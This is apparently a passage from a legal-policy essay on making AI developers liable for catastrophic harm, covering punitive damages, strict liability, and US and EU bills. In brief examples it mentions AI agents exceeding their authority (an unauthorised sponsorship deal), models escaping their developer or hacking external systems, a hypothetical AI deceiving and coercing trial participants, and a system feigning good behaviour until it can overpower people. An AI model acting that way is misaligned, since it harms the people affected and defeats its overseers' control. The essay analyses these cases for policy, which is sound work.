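| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $10 million |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion | $10 million |
| Human extinction | Too large to price | Nothing | Nothing |

Removing the cap would multiply the developer's expected liability for the $10 trillion loss by 500, so an override would still matter a great deal at that scale. But the developer would face only 5% of the expected loss, and its expected liability for extinction would not change.

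The people who run the company would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. That reason is much weaker if they think the risk is tiny or that a competitor will take it anyway.

Liability can even make things worse after a first disaster. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer expecting a ruinous verdict has little left to lose, so it might take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

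One response is to make the other developers pay as well. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan under which frontier companies would together cover whatever the responsible company couldn't pay, much as reactor owners share the cost of a nuclear accident. Riskier companies would pay more, under a formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue. If five developers were worth $500 billion each, victims could in theory collect $2.5 trillion, a quarter of the $10 trillion loss. Each company would also have a reason to care how safely its competitors operate. But the plan does nothing about harms that leave no survivors or working courts.

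### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

The law professor Gabriel Weil has the best-known answer to this problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. He would make developers strictly liable for certain AI harms. When a developer causes an accident that people survive, he would also have courts award punitive damages on top of compensation. These damages would reflect the catastrophe the developer had risked.

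Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They can sue for their injuries. But the developer presumably thought the system was safe, and a system that behaved this way in pursuit of more ambitious goals might have done something far worse.

Suppose a release carries a 10% chance of a survivable accident and $10 billion of expected loss for which nobody could ever collect damages. Punitive damages for the accident would be $10 billion divided by 10%, or $100 billion. Before release, the developer would then expect to pay 10% of that, or $10 billion, which equals the risk it was imposing on everyone else.

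Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each claimant's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the claimant's punitive award, and N is the expected loss that nobody could collect. CP is her ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensation the developer could have expected to owe. The last fraction measures how closely her injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. EP is high if the precautions that would have prevented her injury would also have made a catastrophe much less likely, and EA is the average of this value across all the injuries.

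Suppose an AI agent carried out the attack on the 400 hospital patients on its own. The patients lost $6 million each, or $2.4 billion in total. If the attack had a 10% chance of happening, CT is 10% of that total, or $240 million. Each patient's $6 million loss is one-fortieth of CT, so she gets one-fortieth of N, or $250 million. The 400 awards add up to $100 billion.

In the same essay, Weil suggests that juries could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done. That would make the awards too small. With CT at $2.4 billion instead of $240 million, they would total only $10 billion, and the developer would have expected to pay $1 billion for a $10 billion risk. Juries would instead have to use the harm expected before the release.

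Without the last fraction in the formula, a developer could save money by preventing small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the catastrophic risk untouched. But the fraction would be hard to apply. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, recounts how a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. One expert might call that a minor failure to check with the user, and another might see it as an early sign of a system that ignores limits on its authority.

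Weil also considers a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, before counting future generations. One-millionth of that is $80 billion, which a very large company could pay.

At higher risks, the developer's limited assets become a problem again. In the first example, the developer could pay for only $5 billion of the $100 billion expected loss, leaving $95 billion uncovered. With a 10% chance of a survivable accident, the punitive award would have to be $950 billion, almost twice what the company is worth. The most it could expect to pay is 10% of $500 billion, or $50 billion. That is ten times its expected liability under ordinary law, but only about half of the expected loss.

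The proposal also depends on survivable accidents happening, or at least on developers expecting them. In a reply to a reader of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil conceded that the proposal would not work very well if such accidents were rare. Ramakrishnan offers some evidence that they occur, reporting that a misaligned model (one whose behavior departs from what its developer intended) recently escaped from a frontier AI company and caused mischief outside it. But a system capable of overpowering people might have good reason to behave well until it was ready to do so.

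### What the Supreme Court allows

Weil acknowledges that current tort law is an obstacle to his proposal. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent bases them on a disaster that didn't happen. The conduct requirement may be easier to meet than it looks, since a developer that released a model knowing it might do something terrible could well count as reckless.

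The constitutional obstacle is more serious. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a Utah driver, Curtis Campbell, faced a judgment far above his coverage after his insurer refused to settle claims over a fatal crash. He and his wife sued the insurer for bad faith, and the Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the punitive award violated due process. It set no absolute limit, but said that few awards "exceeding a single-digit ratio" to compensation would be valid, and that the limit may be as low as one to one when the compensation is already large.

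For the attack on 400 patients, a nine-to-one ratio would allow punitive damages of $21.6 billion, and a one-to-one ratio only $2.4 billion. Weil's formula requires $100 billion. If the attack injured one patient, the nine-to-one limit would be $54 million, and the developer would have expected to pay $5.4 million for a $10 billion risk. The limit therefore cuts punitive damages most sharply for small accidents, which are the most useful warnings because they come before anyone suffers a larger loss.

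Weil's defenders could point out that the Court has also considered potential harm. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) largely rules out that argument. A jury had awarded the widow of Jesse Williams, a smoker who died of lung cancer, $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a jury may not punish a company directly for harming people who aren't part of the case. The jury may consider the danger to others only in deciding how blameworthy the company was. The Court also said that the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff. Extinction would kill the hospital patient too, but she is one of 8 billion people, so nearly all of Weil's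 punitive award would be for the danger to everyone else.

A statute could solve part of the problem. Congress or a state legislature could drop the requirement of recklessness, authorize awards based on unrealized risk, and warn developers of the sums in advance. These changes would help in court because judges compare punitive awards with the penalties legislatures have set for similar conduct, and because due process requires fair notice. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt his plan. But the limits in *State Farm* and *Philip Morris* come from the Constitution, so a statute cannot abolish them.

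A legislature would do better to set penalties by statute than to use punitive damages, because the Supreme Court has long been more lenient toward penalties fixed in advance. In 1919 it let a railroad passenger collect a $75 statutory penalty for an overcharge of 66 cents, a ratio of more than 100 to one. The Eighth Amendment's Excessive Fines Clause would still forbid a grossly disproportionate penalty paid to the government.

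Congress could also charge a fee for the risk itself. In the example, the developer would pay $10 billion when it released the model, whether or not an accident followed, so the fee wouldn't depend on warning accidents. Because the fee isn't a punishment for injuring someone, the limits on punitive damages wouldn't directly apply. But an agency would have to estimate the danger before release, which is much of a regulator's work, and it might sensibly refuse to allow the release instead of charging the fee.

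### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

The other half of Weil's plan is strict liability. Without new legislation, courts could impose it mainly through the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Henson (2024) argues at length for applying this rule to AI in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*. In her view, nuclear energy and AI are alike in an essential way, because the creators of both admitted that their technology might do enormous harm and that they didn't fully understand how.

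Most courts use a six-factor test from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. They consider the size of the risk, the effect of care, how common and valuable the activity is, and whether it suits the place where it happens. Not every factor has to be present, but one alone isn't enough. Many judges first ask whether reasonable care would make the activity safe, and apply negligence if it would.

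Henson applies the test to software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study found that one program passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it chose. The program chose patients by predicting the cost of their care, and Black patients' care had historically cost less, partly because they had less access to it. Henson argues that doctors couldn't have discovered this with ordinary care because they never saw the national data behind the predictions.

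This is a poor example for her argument because the developer could do something about the bias, even if the doctors could not. The researchers who found the bias reported that they could reduce it by 84% by changing what the program predicted. If a company can fix a danger that easily, negligence or product liability seems a better fit. The program also poses nothing like the catastrophic risks that make the comparison with nuclear energy persuasive.

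Her argument is stronger for frontier models. Their developers can test for known dangers but can't yet rule out unexpected behavior, so some risk remains even when they are careful. Whether the activity is common depends on how a judge describes it. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models. Henson would drop this factor for AI, along with the one about location, which makes little sense for software.

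Courts' reluctance to apply the rule to suppliers is another obstacle. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a rail car near Chicago, and the railroad argued that the company that shipped it should be strictly liable. A federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that abnormal danger is a property of activities rather than substances, and that careful maintenance could have prevented the leak. An AI developer would make the same argument if a customer had misused its model. A legislature could settle the point by declaring frontier AI abnormally dangerous, as the proposed ARCH Act would.

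Henson would limit strict liability to harm to people, land and personal property from abnormally dangerous uses of AI. She would combine it with two layers of compulsory insurance and a limit on the industry's liability, as in the nuclear system. Her plan would therefore make it easier for victims to win, but it would also restore some of the protection that a cap gives developers.

### The case for negligence

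Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule. His first argument is that strict liability can discourage developers from providing benefits they can't charge for. Suppose people often ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe to take. The answer protects many of them, but a few use it to harm themselves. A developer strictly liable for that harm has a reason to make its model refuse the question. Under negligence, the developer would be liable only if answering was unreasonable.

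Weil replies that governments should subsidize useful AI directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't help here, because the developer would keep the money whether or not its model answered the question. The government would have to subsidize particular answers in particular circumstances, which no agency could realistically do.

This is convincing for everyday uses of AI, but less so for a narrow rule about mass-casualty weapons, since few people need a chatbot's help to make a new virus. Ramakrishnan has two objections even to a narrow rule. First, it would be hard to decide which abilities count. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly dangerous, but the ability to find flaws in complicated code helps both attackers and defenders. Second, once many companies have dangerous models, releasing another one might help defenders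 more than attackers, which a jury in a negligence case could take into account.

More surprisingly, he argues that strict liability can give a company less reason to be careful when a disaster would bankrupt it anyway. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs. For each program, the table shows its cost plus the expected liability, and its cost plus the expected damage.

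| Safety program | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive program, but under strict liability the basic one is cheapest for the developer. A negligence rule can improve on this. If courts regard the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing after a disaster. That is cheaper than $60 million, so the developer chooses the advanced program.

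Ramakrishnan says that a negligence rule would also encourage the comprehensive program, but his figures don't fully support this. If courts required that program, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and buying the basic program and risking bankruptcy would be cheaper. So a negligence rule helps in this example only if courts require less care than society needs.

Weil's punitive damages would partly solve the same problem under strict liability. A safer program would reduce the catastrophic risk and therefore the award after a survivable accident. But this would work only if the developer could pay the award and the Constitution allowed it.

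Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's view that negligence law can't cover the decision to build a dangerous system, and the case law gives him some support. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could similarly find that no reasonable company would have released a particular model. He admits that judges sometimes dismiss such claims out of deference to legislatures or social norms.

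His most worrying point is that every kind of liability may discourage a developer from investigating its model's dangers, because doing so creates evidence that victims can use against it, including to seek punitive damages. The need to prove causation can also reward a riskier release. A developer that runs its model on its own servers may have records showing who used it in an attack, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a jury might at least blame the developer for choosing the riskier method.

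This matters a great deal for existential danger, because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that causes harm and hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose it. He would also consider making executives personally liable if they hadn't hired independent investigators and a catastrophe followed. Executives couldn't pay for a catastrophe either, but losing their own savings might frighten them more than their company's bankruptcy. He still doubts that any change to liability law would be enough.

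### Objections to a rule just for AI

Some critics oppose any liability rule that singles out AI. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that someone who loses a job offer because of his race suffers the same harm whether a manager or an algorithm made the decision, so the same law should cover both. He adds that special rules discourage companies from adopting useful tools and favor large companies, which can afford lawyers and audits.

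That argument is good for hiring and lending, his main examples, but weaker for existential danger. A biased employer can usually pay its victims, but a company that causes a $10 trillion disaster cannot, and existing law has no way to deal with that. A rule limited to frontier developers would also leave out the small firms he wants to protect. His principle does suggest basing the rule on the size of the danger, since a laboratory that created a pandemic virus without AI would pose the same problem.

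Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that judges without technical training could shape the technology in ways nobody intended. He also fears a patchwork of state laws and "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer. He wants Congress to act, and has supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replies that a moratorium could replace emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum".

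Frazier is right that juries would struggle to estimate the chance of extinction. But a regulator that sets a safety standard or an insurer that sets a premium has to make a similar estimate. Waiting for the science to settle also leaves the risk with the public.

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball credits much of American innovation to limited liability and fears that lawsuits could end the software industry's dynamism. He also doubts that liability does much to reduce the worst risks, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. He would consider a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, with developers receiving a safe harbor or firm limits on liability in return.

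Ball's point about managers is a reason not to rely on lawsuits alone, but it doesn't justify a shield, because a company that ignores catastrophic risks may still try to prevent smaller accidents if it would have to pay for them. His compromise would make sense only if the regulator were strong enough to make up for the loss of those lawsuits.

### Who decides that a system is dangerous enough?

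Any special rule needs a trigger, a test that decides which systems it covers. The easiest trigger to apply is the computing power used in training. The failed Illinois immunity bill used it, and a company can calculate it before anyone is hurt. But computing power measures a model's size rather than its danger. According to an article on Lawfare, a fixed size threshold could soon cover too few systems, as smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

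Weil would rely on tests of what a model can and would do. For each route to disaster, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking it and the chance that a capable model would do so. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is capable of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and a 1% chance that it would cause one if capable. Multiplying these figures gives an expected loss of $10 billion. Adding up the expected losses from each route gives a minimum estimate, because evaluators may have missed some routes.

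The second probability is extremely hard to measure. If another expert put it at 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $1 billion, and the punitive award in the earlier example would fall from $100 billion to $10 billion. Jurors would have to choose between these figures after hearing from paid experts on both sides. They would also have to ignore the accident when choosing, because Weil wants the estimate to reflect what the developer should have known before release. A legislature could reduce the guesswork by having an expert agency publish an estimate for each model, which both sides could challenge before any accident.

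Henson builds much of her case on developers' own warnings, and courts generally allow a party's own statements to be used against it. A company that has told the public its technology might kill everyone can hardly claim that serious harm was unforeseeable.

But these warnings are usually about future AI in general, not the model in the lawsuit. Executives may also exaggerate the power of their technology to impress investors. If a warning were enough to bring a company under a stricter rule, the safest legal strategy would be to say nothing. An honest company would then face more liability than a silent competitor with an equally dangerous model.

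The fairest approach is to let test results trigger the special liability rule, and to count warnings only as evidence that a company knew about a danger. Every large developer should have to undergo the tests, whatever its executives say in public. The law should also penalize developers more for concealing bad results than for disclosing them, or they will have a reason to hide them.

### Insurance, regulation or a ban

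Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would propose coverage requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A company that couldn't get affordable coverage couldn't train or release the model, so an insurer more cautious than the developer would have a say in whether it went ahead.

Insurance has the same limitation as lawsuits, however. An insurer would pay nothing after extinction, so it has no financial reason to charge for that risk. Punitive damages for survivable accidents could give it a reason. But California and New York don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so a statute would have to change that rule before the punitive damages and insurance in Weil's plan could work together.

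Regulation before release doesn't depend on what a company can pay or on anyone surviving to sue. An agency can require tests, order a developer to fix a problem, or forbid a release. Although Ramakrishnan defends negligence, he concludes that society needs this kind of regulation, with independent experts who have the legal power to check developers' work. The main drawbacks are that the agency may lack expertise, move too slowly, or give in to political pressure. Liability remains useful for injuries the agency failed to prevent.

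The higher the risk, the stronger the case for prevention. Treasury Secretary Bessent has remarked on laboratories that warn of a 10% chance of destroying the world. If extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, that chance amounts to an expected loss of $8 quadrillion, dozens of times the world's annual output and more than any fee, insurance policy or punitive award could cover. If the 10% estimate were right, the sensible response would be to stop the laboratories from proceeding.

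In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI, which Congress has not passed. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke or tried to evade the rules would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

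The prison sentences address a weakness of liability, because an executive can go to prison even if the company can't pay a $10 trillion judgment. Prosecutors could also act on an attempt before any disaster. But Americans would still bear the risk if the ban failed to stop a developer in another country, so the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls.

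It is also hard to define what should trigger the ban. Under one definition, the ban would cover a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models may already meet this definition. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Ramakrishnan quotes, reports that several models now meet or exceed human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. The other definition covers systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". This is much closer to the real danger, but nobody can directly test for that capability without taking the risk that the ban is meant to prevent.

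## Could ordinary legislation remove the shields?

Ordinary legislation could remove most of the shields, but a state could remove far fewer than Congress could. A state can void a developer's disclaimers and make it strictly liable, but it cannot remove federal protections. Congress could repeal those created by statute, and its members have proposed several bills that would each remove some of them, but none has become law. The European Union has gone further, with product liability rules that cover software and apply to products marketed after December 9, 2026.

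### A state law for catastrophes

The broadest state proposal is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act*, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. It has no force until a state legislature adopts it. The bill would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. If the model caused a catastrophe, its developer would be strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness or a defect.

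Judges would no longer have to decide whether frontier AI resembles blasting. Because the declaration covers development and training as well as release, it would also apply to harm from a model that a company ran only internally, which product liability law would not cover.

The Act applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run and that control a frontier model. The model must also be capable of causing catastrophic harm. This capability requirement partly answers the objection that computing power is a poor measure of danger. It would be hard to apply before an accident but fairly easy afterward, because the catastrophe would be good evidence of what the model could do.

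Under the ARCH Act, any one of four kinds of harm would trigger strict liability: at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 3444, the failed Illinois immunity bill, would have ended every family's claim at the 100th death, whereas the ARCH Act would free every family from having to prove negligence at that point. Families in a disaster with 99 deaths could still sue under ordinary law, so the sudden change at the threshold would be much less harsh than under SB 3444.

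The rule could still produce strange results, because deaths and injuries count toward the total if one developer's models cause them within 12 months. Suppose an attack injures 400 hospital patients in March, and another injures 100 people elsewhere in October. The March victims would qualify for strict liability only after the October attack. Until then, the developer would have a reason to settle with them cheaply. The rule could also cover deaths that happen one at a time, including suicides, if the families could trace 100 of them in a year to one company's models.

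The infrastructure test has no minimum number of victims. It covers systems so vital that losing them would debilitate the country or the state. A regional power grid would qualify, but one hospital's dialysis ward probably wouldn't. The patient in the original hospital example, who was the only person injured, would still have to prove negligence.

### Who would pay under the ARCH Act

Liability would be joint and several, so victims could collect the whole award from any one responsible developer. That company would then have to recover the others' shares itself. Suppose one frontier developer trains a model, another retrains it to be better at chemistry, and the retrained model helps someone make a weapon that causes $3 billion in losses. Even if the second company were two-thirds responsible, the victims could collect all $3 billion from the first. If the second company were bankrupt,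 the first would probably never recover the second company's $2 billion share.

Companies under common control would be liable too if they shared day-to-day authority over AI development. A parent company that ran the research therefore couldn't avoid liability by putting its models in a subsidiary with few assets. Passive investors would not be liable. A state attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no such limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure.

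The Act would exempt businesses that only use, resell or build on a model, along with cloud providers, universities and ordinary users. In the hospital example, the small company that sold the coding assistant would owe nothing under the Act, though the patient could still sue it for negligence.

This exemption makes sense for most businesses, which can't control the underlying model, but not for one that deliberately makes a model more dangerous. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A small firm could download the weights, remove the safety training and give the altered model away. If it had never done a frontier-size training run, it would be exempt from the Act, while the original developer could owe the full cost of a resulting disaster.

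Under the Act, a developer that publishes weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any copy or altered version for five years after release. A time limit is reasonable, since nobody can recall published weights, and after five years an attacker could probably find a better model. But the Act's main rule makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm with no time limit, and the Act doesn't make clear whether the five-year limit overrides it. A victim harmed in the sixth year would rely on the main rule, and the developer would argue that the specific provision on published weights takes priority.

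The Future of Life Institute has also drafted a companion bill for smaller injuries. Its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) summarizes the bill, which would classify frontier models as products under a state's existing product liability rules. A family could sue without 99 other victims but would have to prove that the model was defective. The bill would therefore do more than the ARCH Act for most people suing AI companies today. It would also let courts hold distributors and deployers jointly liable, although the same summary describes liability as falling only on frontier developers.

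### Which shields would survive a state law?

The ARCH Act would remove most of the protection that developers get from contracts. It would override terms that limit liability and void any promise by another business to indemnify a frontier developer. It would also stop a developer from arguing that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

The Act is less clear about crimes by other people. A victim would still have to show that the model caused the harm, so the developer could argue that an attacker's crime broke the causal chain. The traditional rule on abnormally dangerous activities, as stated in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, covers harm that a third person causes innocently, negligently or recklessly, but its list omits deliberate crimes. A state that wanted to cover terrorism would do well to add a sentence that includes deliberate crimes.

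State damages caps could also limit what victims recover under the Act. A court would probably find that the Act displaces an earlier state safe harbor, because a developer can't be both immune and strictly liable for the same harm. But a cap can apply alongside strict liability, so a judge could hold the developer liable without proof of fault and then cut a victim's award from $6 million to $1 million. To prevent this, the legislature would have to write an exemption from its cap into the Act.

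Federal law would keep several shields in place:

- **Arbitration clauses.** The ARCH Act overrides them, but the Federal Arbitration Act would displace that provision.
- **Section 230.** Where it applies, it bars liability under inconsistent state law.
- **The First Amendment.** A developer could still argue that its model's answers are protected speech.
- **Protection for government suppliers.** A developer that met the conditions of the SAFETY Act or the government contractor defense could still use them.
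- **The nuclear cap.** The Price-Anderson Act limits the liability of anyone responsible for a covered nuclear accident. If an AI system caused a reactor to melt down, its developer could benefit from a limit that Congress wrote for the nuclear industry.

Congress could also block the whole Act. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would impose a three-year ban on state laws that target AI development, and that ban would almost certainly cover a statute that declares such development abnormally dangerous.

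The Act would apply whenever a model was available in the state, even if the accident happened elsewhere and injured no resident. A court would probably refuse to apply it that broadly, because due process requires a significant connection between a state and the dispute it regulates.

### The AI LEAD Act

A federal claim would avoid many of these problems. The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court. State immunities and caps wouldn't limit this federal claim. The bill is much broader than the ARCH Act because it covers AI systems of any size and has no minimum number of victims. It would also allow claims for financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

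A claimant could win by showing that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings or broke an express promise about it. She could also win without proving carelessness if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Danger from reasonably foreseeable misuse would count, which would help the hospital patient a great deal. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes him comparing AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the maker.

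The bill defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't easily argue that a dangerous ability wasn't part of the design. But someone who alleged a careless design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. For a frontier model, that might mean hiring experts to explain how the company should have trained it. The claimant wouldn't have to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and a jury could sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself.

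Under the bill, a developer couldn't defeat these claims just by showing that it had obeyed safety regulations, including federal ones.

The bill would also ban contract terms that waive a claimant's rights or unreasonably limit liability. A $100 cap on a permanently injured user's claim would almost certainly be unenforceable. The effect on arbitration is less certain. The bill forbids language that "proscribes any forum or procedure", and an arbitration clause does keep people out of court. But the Supreme Court won't read another statute as overriding the Federal Arbitration Act without a clear command from Congress, and this bill never mentions arbitration. Congress did name arbitration expressly in 2022, when it made an exception for sexual assault and harassment claims.

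Indemnities might also survive, because they don't reduce what a victim can collect and so might not count as limits on liability. The ARCH Act deals with this problem much more clearly.

The two bills also treat small businesses very differently. Under the AI LEAD Act, if a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. This could help someone injured by a foreign company's model, but it could ruin a small business that had done nothing wrong. After a disaster large enough to bankrupt a frontier developer, such a business could rarely pay enough to make much difference to the victims.

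The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even over earlier injuries. Families already suing OpenAI might also be able to bring federal claims if they met the four-year time limit. States could adopt stronger protections, and the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the bill as a safety net of minimal protection.

The bill doesn't mention Section 230 either. Judges are reluctant to find that Congress has partly repealed one statute by passing another that doesn't mention it, so a developer could still raise Section 230 as a defense. PolicyRisk's tracker entry, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill only as introduced.

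### The bills to narrow or repeal Section 230

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act to remove Section 230 protection for AI. According to Hawley's office, they were worried about deepfakes and other harms, and wanted to avoid repeating what they saw as Congress's mistakes with social media (*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, 2023).

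The U.S. Senate bill *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023) is less than a page long. It would remove Section 230 as a defense in any civil or criminal case where the conduct at issue "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. It would keep a separate immunity for companies that remove objectionable material in good faith.

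The word "involves" makes the bill broader than its title suggests. A website whose AI tool corrected the spelling in a user's false accusation is immune today but might not be under the bill. The R Street Institute and others objected in a coalition letter that the definition of generative AI could cover autocorrect and other everyday features, and that websites would lose the ability to end weak lawsuits early. This is a good objection, but Congress could meet it by removing the immunity only when AI contributed to whatever made the content unlawful.

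In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Tech Policy Press. BillTrack50's *US S1993* records that the bill died on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended.

Other proposals would repeal Section 230 for everyone. In December 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin and eight colleagues from both parties introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would end the law two years after enactment. Supporters see the deadline as a way to make technology companies negotiate a replacement. But the companies could spend those two years persuading Congress to postpone or cancel the repeal.

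California lawmakers favor this bill, partly because they can't remove the immunity themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Section 230 Of The Federal Communications Decency Act Of 1996* (2026) analyzes a resolution that only asks Congress to act.

Fully repealing Section 230 would affect far more than AI. In a 1995 case that helped prompt the law, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts because it screened them. An earlier ruling had treated CompuServe, which didn't screen posts, more like a newsstand. Without Section 230, courts could again penalize companies for trying to remove harmful material. That risk is hard to justify when the immunity probably doesn't cover most of what chatbots write.

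According to Barnes & Thornburg, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would fully repeal Section 230 after two years and allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against AI developers. It would also make waivers and unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable. Developers of advanced AI that refused to take part in mandatory federal evaluations could face fines of at least $1 million a day.

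Blackburn's proposal would remove a wider range of shields than any other federal proposal. It also covers copyright, children's safety, data centers and political bias, so it gives almost every interest group something to oppose. She released it as a discussion draft on March 18, 2026, without formally introducing it.

### Liability for what AI agents do

The AI Agent Accountability Act followed a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI models entered external computer systems without permission. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced it on October 1, the day after Hawley chaired a hearing on the subject. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they introduced the bill, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they announced it.

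The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Prosecutors currently have to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. But Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that no employee of an AI company told the agents to break into anything. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he wouldn't look to the current law for such a case. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, thought a company could no longer claim ignorance after several incidents.

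*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a US Senate bill that would make developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable if they failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. People and businesses operating an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against developers and operators.

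Any developer of a strong coding model knows that it can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is essentially a negligence test. That test works well for compensation, but it is a low standard for sending someone to prison, and Murphy has said executives could go to prison. Recklessness would be a fairer standard for criminal cases, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had earlier spoken of liability for reckless design.

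The civil provision would also have to overcome a shield in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bars suits under the Act over the negligent design of software. The Act also defines damage and loss in terms of computers, data and related costs. If the bill removed the bar but left those definitions unchanged, the hospital might be able to sue over its disabled systems, but the patient with heart damage would have to rely on state tort law, which the Act doesn't displace.

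Trahan's CLAIM Act (the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act) would more directly help third parties harmed by AI agents, whose main problem is usually proving a claim rather than escaping a contract. She released it as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

The prospects for either proposal are uncertain. Roll Call reports that most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at the hearing stressed competition with China, and that his position put him at odds with the White House. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

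### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has already passed a law that removes several of these shields. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces one from 1985 and treats software, including AI, as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. An AI developer therefore counts as a manufacturer, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. She must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered a covered injury and that the defect caused it.

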